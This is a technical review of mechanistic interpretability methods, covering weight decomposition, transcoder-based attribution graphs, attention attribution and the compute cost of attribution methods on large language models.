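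Adversarial search over ablation strengths can catch errors that random ablation misses when subcomponents are redundant. Suppose ten subcomponents form an OR gate and are all wrongly assigned an importance of zero. If their strengths are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the output is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a₁₀), which is nearly always close to 1. The average squared error is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.00002, so random ablation hardly penalises the mistake. An adversary would set all ten strengths to zero and produce an error of 1.

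### Decomposing a small language model

The model in the Goodfire study has four layers and 67 million parameters, compared with about 8 billion in Llama 3.1 8B. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were ever active. On average, the decomposition used 205 at each token position, or about nine per matrix.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would be enough to train a model to the same loss.

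| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents therefore reproduce the weights well when all are present, but the few hundred marked as important don't fully explain the model's predictions. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey compare these figures favourably with the 10% for GPT-4 because they decomposed every layer, whereas the SAE replaced only one. But the models differ so much in size and training that the percentages are hard to compare.

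The adversarial test is harder to pass. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging ablation, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the result shows that some combinations of subcomponents with low importance still matter a great deal.

VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. It used about the same number of subcomponents when the number available was varied from half to four times the original, while transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP blocks, used more features when they had larger dictionaries. This is probably because VPD's ablation test restores subcomponents marked as unimportant at random strengths. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, restoring the unimportant copies this way would distort the output.

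VPD also offers a way to attribute attention scores. In the second layer, it found 15 active subcomponents in the query matrix and 48 in the key matrix, most of them spread across several heads. If we leave aside the model's encoding of position, a head's attention score from position i to position j is a sum of terms of the form

(v_Q · xᵢ)(u_Q · u_K)(v_K · xⱼ),

one for each of the 720 pairs, where u_Q and u_K are the parts of the two subcomponents that belong to that head. Each term goes to a pair, so there is no need to divide a product between its query and its key. One query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", for example, and one key subcomponent responds to the word "it".

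To check that such descriptions are useful, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, which they present as a proof of concept. This tests the descriptions more directly than reading examples does, because it requires predicting what a change to the weights will do.

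## Attribution graphs built from transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations at one point in a network as features, but tracing how one of these features affects a later one still means going through the MLP neurons in between. A transcoder replaces those neurons. It takes an MLP block's input, computes a few active features from it, and adds up their output directions to predict the block's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built on earlier work with transcoders to produce attribution graphs, each of which covers one prompt. A graph's nodes are mostly learned features, and its edges are their linear effects on one another and on the output.

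### Replacing the MLPs

A per-layer transcoder predicts only the output of its own layer's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues instead used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features and the predicted MLP output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc x_ℓ)

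ŷ_ℓ = the sum of W_dec(j→ℓ) a_j over all layers j up to ℓ.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(κ ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ),

where y_ℓ is the MLP's real output, λ and κ are constants, and dᵢ joins all the output vectors of feature i into one long vector. The first sum runs over layers and the second over features.

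Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions produced a model that chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test is hard because errors in early layers disturb the inputs of later ones, and because the prompts excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

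### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

A substitute that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its activations, attention weights and layer normalisation divisors.
2. Compute the transcoder's features from the recorded residual stream.
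3. Add the error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ to each predicted MLP output, as a constant.
4. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

This corrected version, which they call the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds of the features. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is multiplication by constants and addition, so the effect of feature s on the input of feature t is

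A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t).

The weight w(s→t) sums the contributions of every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, including routes from every layer to which s writes. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. A feature's input, before the threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, with no interaction terms. For example, if feature t receives 3 from one feature, 1.5 from a token and −0.5 from an error node, its input is 4.

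One backward pass computes all the edges into a node, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. The total compute therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

The edges are exact only for a feature's input, because the threshold can create interactions. If two features each add 2 to the input of a third feature with a threshold of 3, removing either one turns the third feature off, as in an AND gate. The graph shows two edges of 2 but doesn't show that both are necessary.

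The edges are also exact only for the substitute. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 7, leaving an error of 3. If an intervention halved the MLP's real output to 5, the substitute might give 3.5 + 3 = 6.5, because its error stays fixed. The original model would also recompute its attention weights and divisors, which the substitute keeps fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

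### Pruning, and how much of the graph is error

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The influence of one node on another is the product of the edges along a path, summed over all paths. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influences are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

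By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the pruned graph had 55 nodes, compared with 236 when pruning kept 95% of the influence. The influence calculation uses absolute values, so two paths with opposite effects both count as influential, even if they cancel.

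The same calculation gives two scores that show how much of a graph is error. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, weighted towards influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens.

| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
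|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence starts at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Losses accumulate along a path, so if features and tokens supply 80% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. Shorter paths lose less, and cross-layer transcoders shorten them. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

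On unusual text, the errors can hide all of the computation the graph is meant to explain. Haiku refused a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model reaches "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

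After pruning, they read the passages that activate each feature, labelled the features, and grouped those that play similar roles on this prompt. The "Texas" group, for example, includes a feature for Texan law and government, although the law is irrelevant here. The grouped graph contains three main routes to the answer:

- "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "Austin" both directly and through a group they labelled "say Austin".
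- "Capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "Austin" both ways.
- "Dallas" promotes "Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

The graph therefore suggests that the model does both: it takes the two steps and also uses a shortcut.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues changed feature activations in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

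They also traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that runs through "California". When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, since general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that answer. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required stronger activations.

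### What the interventions can confirm

Some of the agreement between a graph and the results of an intervention is automatic. Ameisen and colleagues apply an intervention up to a chosen layer and fix the MLP outputs in that range, so the effect on a directly connected feature within the range follows from the same arithmetic as the edge. Effects on later features and on the model's answer can differ from the graph's prediction, so they test whether the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, and they put the most weight on changes in the answer.

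Another weakness is the size of the interventions. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. With interventions this large, the experiments can confirm the direction of an effect more easily than its size.

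For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the size, but it couldn't reliably predict the new last digit.

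Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the small model. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influences in the graphs. In another test, they made the same change in the substitute and in the original. The resulting changes in activations were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but differed much more in later layers. They froze the attention weights in both models, so this test leaves out any error due to attention.

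Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and the published cases come from the successes. They add that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attribution graphs sometimes fail because they contain only active features. In Haiku, for example, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are missing from the graph unless the researcher adds them.

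### Attributing attention to pairs of features

The frozen attention weights are a more serious limitation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. The model produces this completion mainly through query and key composition, which the graph omits.

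Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. They write the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features, which splits the attention score into one term for every pair:

score = Σ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position. Each term belongs to a pair of features, as in VPD's split of attention scores. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which researchers sort by the size of their terms.

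They also need to know which heads carried each edge. Two transcoder features several layers apart can be connected through an enormous number of sequences of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that any route passes through at most one head. A head's share of the edge from s to t is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × the head's attention weight.

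However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so these edges may be accurate only very close to the prompt under study.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues chose the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most to the relevant edges and suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate, as in self-repair.

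Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they conflict. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question, as one might expect.

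These scores still don't fully explain where a head attends, because the softmax weighs each position's score against all the others. Errors also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads' attention depended on a "correct answer" feature on "1945", but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed that feature.

### The right output by another mechanism

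A transcoder learns to match the outputs of the MLPs, and several mechanisms can give the same outputs. Suppose a model has inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1. Its first MLP computes p = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if a and b are both on. Its second computes q = ReLU(p + c − 1), which is 1 if all three are on. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs perfectly with two features in the first layer:

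- ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which writes p to the first MLP's output and q to the second's
- ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which writes only p.

The resulting graph connects the three inputs directly to q and omits the middle step, p, even though removing p from the model would remove q.

The training loss favours this shortcut. When all three inputs are on, a transcoder that follows the model's two steps needs two active features, while the shortcut needs one. The penalty for that one feature is also small, because it depends on the length of the joined output vector. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of two layers gives a joined length of √2 instead of 2.

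A per-layer transcoder would need a feature in the second layer to produce q. But that feature could read a, b and c from the residual stream instead of p, so per-layer transcoders can also get the mechanism wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues describe an example from a real model where the cross-layer graph may be unfaithful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in the first layer. If these features only amplify one signal, the shorter graph is easier to read and loses little. But the per-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other, and the cross-layer graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the same interaction occurs in the original model.

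Attribution graphs provide hypotheses, which researchers then have to test on the original model. Neither per-layer nor cross-layer transcoders were clearly better. When researchers changed an earlier feature, both types predicted the direction of later changes about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer later, but in the largest transcoders their errors grew slightly faster after that.

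Interventions can expose a skipped step only if someone thinks to test it. In the example with three inputs, a researcher who trusted the graph would have no reason to remove p. Comparing graphs from both types of transcoder is one way to find such steps, since a feature that appears in only one graph is a good candidate for an intervention.

### Replications and open tools

Independent groups have reproduced the method on smaller models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had already found neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had 589,824 features and predicted the same token as the model 59% of the time.

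The graph contained relevant features, and finding them did not require the hand-designed experiments of the earlier study. But the feature with the largest effect on "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another was active only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire had selected the features from a single prompt, so averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner result.

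Transcoders may not be necessary, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports similar results on the Dallas question using Llama's ordinary MLP neurons. This supports the transcoder findings but weakens the case for using so much compute to train transcoders.

Other groups have extended the graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators. In SD3.5-medium, one of these generators, intervening on features chosen from the graph did less damage than intervening on features chosen because they were active together, but still destroyed a third of the objects.

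Anyone can now produce attribution graphs for some open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and an interface on the website Neuronpedia. By August 2025, the interface had added interventions and graphs for Qwen3 4B (Lin, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, 2025). Neuronpedia (2026) lists a tool from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention in the graphs. Grouping features by hand is still slow, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate it.

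Training the transcoders is the harder part. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library for this, described in *CLT-Forge*, and used it to train a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2. When they trained directly for the replacement score, the results were unstable.

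Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably the largest language model in these published studies, though Anthropic hasn't disclosed its size. The largest open models traced with transcoders have about 4 billion parameters, and the graphs for at least one of them, Gemma-3-4b-it, use per-layer transcoders. The study of Llama's MLP neurons used a model with 8 billion parameters. Companies may have traced larger models without publishing the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 GPU-hours, so the method is feasible at that size for a well-funded group.

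## Which methods can be run on large models

The compute a method needs depends mainly on how many times it runs the model and how long each run takes. Each additional unit doubles the number of runs needed for exact Shapley values, while attribution patching needs the same few passes regardless of the number of units.

### The cost of each method

In this table, n is the number of units, P the number of sampled orders and K the number of steps. Compute is per prompt unless otherwise noted.

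| Method | Cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ runs | a unit's average effect over all contexts | whether units are redundant or jointly necessary |
| Sampled Shapley values | about P × n runs | the same, with sampling error | the same |
| Single ablation | n + 1 runs | units the intact model depends on | redundant units |
| Ablation of every pair | about n²/2 runs | redundancy between two units | redundancy among three or more |
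| SPEX | about 20,000 runs for 100 units; ProxySPEX needs about a tenth | a few large interactions | redundancy in large groups |
| Conditional co-ablation | about 2n runs | backups for a chosen set of units | backups for any other units |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | units with roughly linear effects | redundant units, saturated attention |
| Integrated gradients, all units together | K forward and backward passes | some joint effects | the effect of one unit alone |
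| Mask learning | thousands of forward and backward passes per task | a small set of units sufficient for the task | interchangeable units it leaves out |
| Transcoder graph | training once, then about one backward pass per active feature | routes between features | inactive features, how heads choose where to attend, anything in the error nodes |

Circuit searches usually score edges, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The same kind of graph has 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small and 1,592,881 for Llama-3.1-8B. ACDC needs a run for each candidate edge, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Edge attribution patching scores all the edges in one forward and backward pass. Rai and colleagues tried patching every edge exactly, but only on GPT-2 and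 with 200 examples instead of their usual 600.

Many search methods have had little testing beyond small models. Seth and colleagues tested six of the 13 algorithms in their library on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but checked the other seven only on the IOI task in GPT-2.

### The numbers for Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, or 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in total. The estimates below assume 0.01 seconds per run on a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.009 seconds on Qwen3-8B with an H100 GPU and 16 runs per batch. Gong and colleagues' co-ablation of Llama-3.1-8B works out to about 0.004 seconds per run, and the ProxySPEX experiment on the same model to about 0.015.

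The estimates assume that a forward and backward pass together take 0.07 seconds. That figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, where 1,024 gradient calculations took about 73 seconds.

| Method | 1,024 heads | 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | impossible (about 10³⁰⁸ runs) | impossible |
| Sampled Shapley values, 1,000 orders | 2.8 hours | 53 days |
| Ablation of every pair | 1.5 hours | 33 years |
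| Integrated gradients, one unit at a time, 10 steps | 12 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Conditional co-ablation | 20 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| Single ablation | 10 seconds | 1.3 hours |
| Integrated gradients, all units together, 10 steps | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| Attribution patching | about 0.1 seconds | about 0.1 seconds |
| Mask learning, 5,000 steps | about 7 minutes per task | about 7 minutes per task |

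Every method except exact Shapley values is practical for the heads, at least on a few prompts. For the neurons, single ablation is possible on one prompt but would take more than five days on a hundred prompts. It would take just as long to score each neuron separately at every position of one 100-token prompt. The gradient methods would produce those separate scores with no additional passes.

Applying integrated gradients to one unit at a time makes little sense at this size, because it only approximates an effect that a single patched run measures directly. Zhang and Wang estimated that it would take 25 GPU-days per task. Their tasks had 50 to 200 prompts, so that estimate works out to one to four seconds per gradient. At 0.07 seconds per gradient, 50 prompts would take about ten hours, but patching every head would take less than ten minutes.

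Second-order corrections can take longer than patching. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a four-step correction for 256 neurons took about 132 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons took between 53 and 125 seconds. Gradients save time when a few passes score every unit. If a method needs separate passes for each unit, patching is usually faster, and it is exact.

### Using coarser units

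Treating each attention block and MLP block as a unit reduces Llama-3.1-8B to 64 units. Ablating every pair of units takes about 20 seconds, and ablating the units one after another in 1,000 sampled orders takes 11 minutes. But the scores don't show which head or neuron in a block matters, and opposite effects within a block can cancel.

A block can also be too large to interpret. In mixture-of-experts models, a single expert is a possible compromise. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts are less polysemantic than the neurons of ordinary MLPs. It also warns that a short label for an expert can hide the expert's interactions with other experts or its dependence on the prompt, and recommends checking labels by ablation.

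### Screening with gradients and confirming with ablation

Screening keeps the small units but measures only some of them exactly. A general procedure has four steps:

1. Score every unit with attribution patching.
2. Patch the units one at a time, starting with the largest estimates, until the measured effects are too small to matter.
3. Patch random groups of the remaining units to look for large effects that the gradients missed.
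4. Ablate the confirmed units together and repeat the screen, to look for backups.

For the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a screen followed by 1,000 patches would take about ten seconds per prompt instead of 1.3 hours. The third step uses groups because a few missed neurons are hard to find one by one. If the gradients missed ten important neurons, a random sample of 200 would include any of them less than 1% of the time. The fourth step relies on a finding by Gong and colleagues that gradients can find backups if researchers compare the intact model with the ablated one. They showed this only for the heads of GPT-2 small.

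The number of patches needed depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues measured the total error across a layer's neurons as a share of their total effect. To bring this error below 1% in Gemma-2-9B, they had to patch 32 neurons per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual recall. Finding the ten most important neurons was much easier, and 256 patches were enough to identify nearly all of them.

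Screening also makes it possible to search for interactions between neurons. A set of 100 selected neurons has only 4,950 pairs, and ablating them all takes less than a minute. But this search can't detect redundancy between a selected neuron and one that the screen discarded.

Attention patterns can be used to screen components without gradients. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on 72 million attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Training took less than 100 GPU-hours, and the image model also worked on StarCoder2 models it hadn't been trained on, with a modest loss of accuracy. They used the patterns to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of code correctly, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Removing a few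 of the heads identified this way improved accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made performance collapse. The patterns show where a head attends but not what it writes, so they are better for choosing heads to ablate than for measuring each head's contribution.

### Sharing trained dictionaries

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but other researchers can reuse the result. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 GPU-hours, which would be enough to ablate every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B on about 3,000 prompts. The library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists ready-made transcoders for Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, GPT-OSS 20B, and Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion.

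Anyone who uses a shared dictionary is also limited to the features it contains. One of the library's examples applies transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma-2 2B to the version trained to follow instructions. Any features that the later training added could be missing from the resulting graph.

A second training run may also produce a different dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder of the pair, and more than three-quarters of these matched features were close copies of individual MLP neurons. In transcoders with a million features, only 22,000 had a close match, and these accounted for 13.7% of feature activations.

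An argument for using neurons directly is that they come with the model and are the same for everyone. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a single matrix to correct each MLP's output. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than one built from transcoders, though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Neurons were also much worse at representing specific two-word phrases. They almost never responded to the right phrase, while transcoder features did in 75.6% of cases.

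They also built a neuron graph for Gemma 3 27B-it to study how the model expresses distress after a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. The graph contained neurons related to apology and distress, but they had used a language model to filter the neurons for those themes, so finding them is weak evidence that the whole graph is readable.

### Memory, precision and long prompts

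The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 GB at 16 bits per number and 32 GB at 32 bits. People usually run large models at 16 bits, but rounding at that precision can hide the effect of a single neuron. The common bfloat16 format stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so a neuron that changes a logit of 20 by 0.03 would appear to do nothing. Rounding matters even at 32 bits. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final scores at 64 bits, the improvement from their correction on Gemma-2-9B fell from 17–26% to 10–23%.

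Cross-layer transcoders need a lot of memory because each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with 42 layers, such as Gemma 2 9B, each feature has 21.5 of these vectors on average. With 5 million features and vectors of 3,584 entries, the output vectors alone contain about 385 billion numbers, more than 40 times the number of parameters in the model. Researchers can load the vectors from disk as needed, which saves memory but takes longer.

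Long prompts make each run slower and increase the memory needed to store activations. Storing the activations of all the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 0.9 MB per token at 16 bits, or 92 GB for 100,000 tokens. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt length. The model's 1,024 heads have about a billion weights on a 1,000-token prompt and ten trillion on a 100,000-token one, although about half are zero because heads can't attend to later tokens. On long prompts, a method that uses attention weights therefore has to recompute them in pieces or cover only a few heads and positions.

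Graphs can also exceed tools' size limits. By default, *circuit-tracer* includes at most 7,500 features in a graph. At 235 active features per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, this would cover only about 32 tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models run only a few of their experts for each token, so a run takes much less time than it would in a dense model with the same total number of parameters. All the experts usually still have to fit in memory.

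Mixture-of-experts layers also cause a problem for gradients. Changing one activation can switch which experts a later layer uses, which makes the output jump. Suppose a layer uses one expert at a time, and expert A would give a score of 2 and expert B a score of 5. A patch that switches the layer from A to B raises the score by 3. But the slope is zero both before and after the switch, so averaging gradients over any number of steps gives an estimate of zero.

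Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested how accurately the effects of swapping experts can be predicted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which choose eight experts per layer from pools of 256 and 128. They replaced an active expert with an inactive one in two or three layers and predicted the change in the model's preference between two answers. A five-step second-order estimate had an average error of 0.055 logits for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma. When they forced later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014, even though the interventions kept more than 90% of their average effect. Using 20 steps instead of five barely helped when later layers were free to change experts.

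They therefore added an estimate of the effect of expert switches, based on the model's selection rules and the recorded outputs of its experts. This reduced the error by 22% to 63%, depending on the model and the set of questions. However, the calculation currently takes longer than running the interventions, so replacing experts directly is better when there are few candidates.

### The largest models studied so far

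The table shows some of the largest published examples by late 2026. Unpublished work may have gone further.

| Method | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-32B, neurons in three layers; Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, experts | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
| Attribution patching | the same two models | none known |
| Sampled Shapley values, internal units | Mixtral 8x7B, experts | none known |
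| Interaction search and co-ablation, heads | Llama-3.1-8B | none known |
| Integrated gradients over edges, mask learning | Llama-3.1-8B | none known |
| ACDC | Pythia-1.4B | none known |
| Graph of MLP neurons | Gemma 3 27B-it | none known |
| Transcoder graph | Gemma-3-4b-it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed |
| Weight decomposition | a 67-million-parameter model | none known |

The Chinchilla example is a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind of how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

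A model's size alone is a poor guide to how completely a study covered it. The Mixtral study scored 256 units, while Arora and colleagues scored individual neurons at every token position in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Outsiders with enough GPUs can repeat the work on open models, but they can't repeat the studies of Chinchilla or Haiku, which require the companies' own weights. For a closed model, they can vary the prompt and compute scores for its tokens, as researchers did when they applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini. This works best if the company provides log probabilities.

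### Choosing a method for a question

The best method depends on the question, the number of units and whether the model's weights are available. Only the methods in the first two rows of this table can be used without the weights.

| Question | Where to start | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens mattered? | Sampled Shapley values, with words or sentences as units if the prompt is long | Rewrite the important words and run the model again |
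| Which words mattered only together? | SPEX or ProxySPEX | Replace the words separately, then together |
| Which head or expert does the model depend on? | Single ablation | Repeat with another type of ablation and new prompts |
| Which neuron or learned feature does it depend on? | Attribution patching | Patch the highest-scoring units, then random groups of the rest |
| Which components are enough for a task? | EAP-IG, or a learned mask if there is time to train one | Ablate everything outside the circuit, then the circuit itself |
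| What mechanism produced this answer? | A graph of MLP neurons, or of transcoder features if a transcoder exists | Change the intermediate features in the original model and predict the new answer |
| Which component takes over when another fails? | Conditional co-ablation | Remove the main components and stop the suspected backups from responding |
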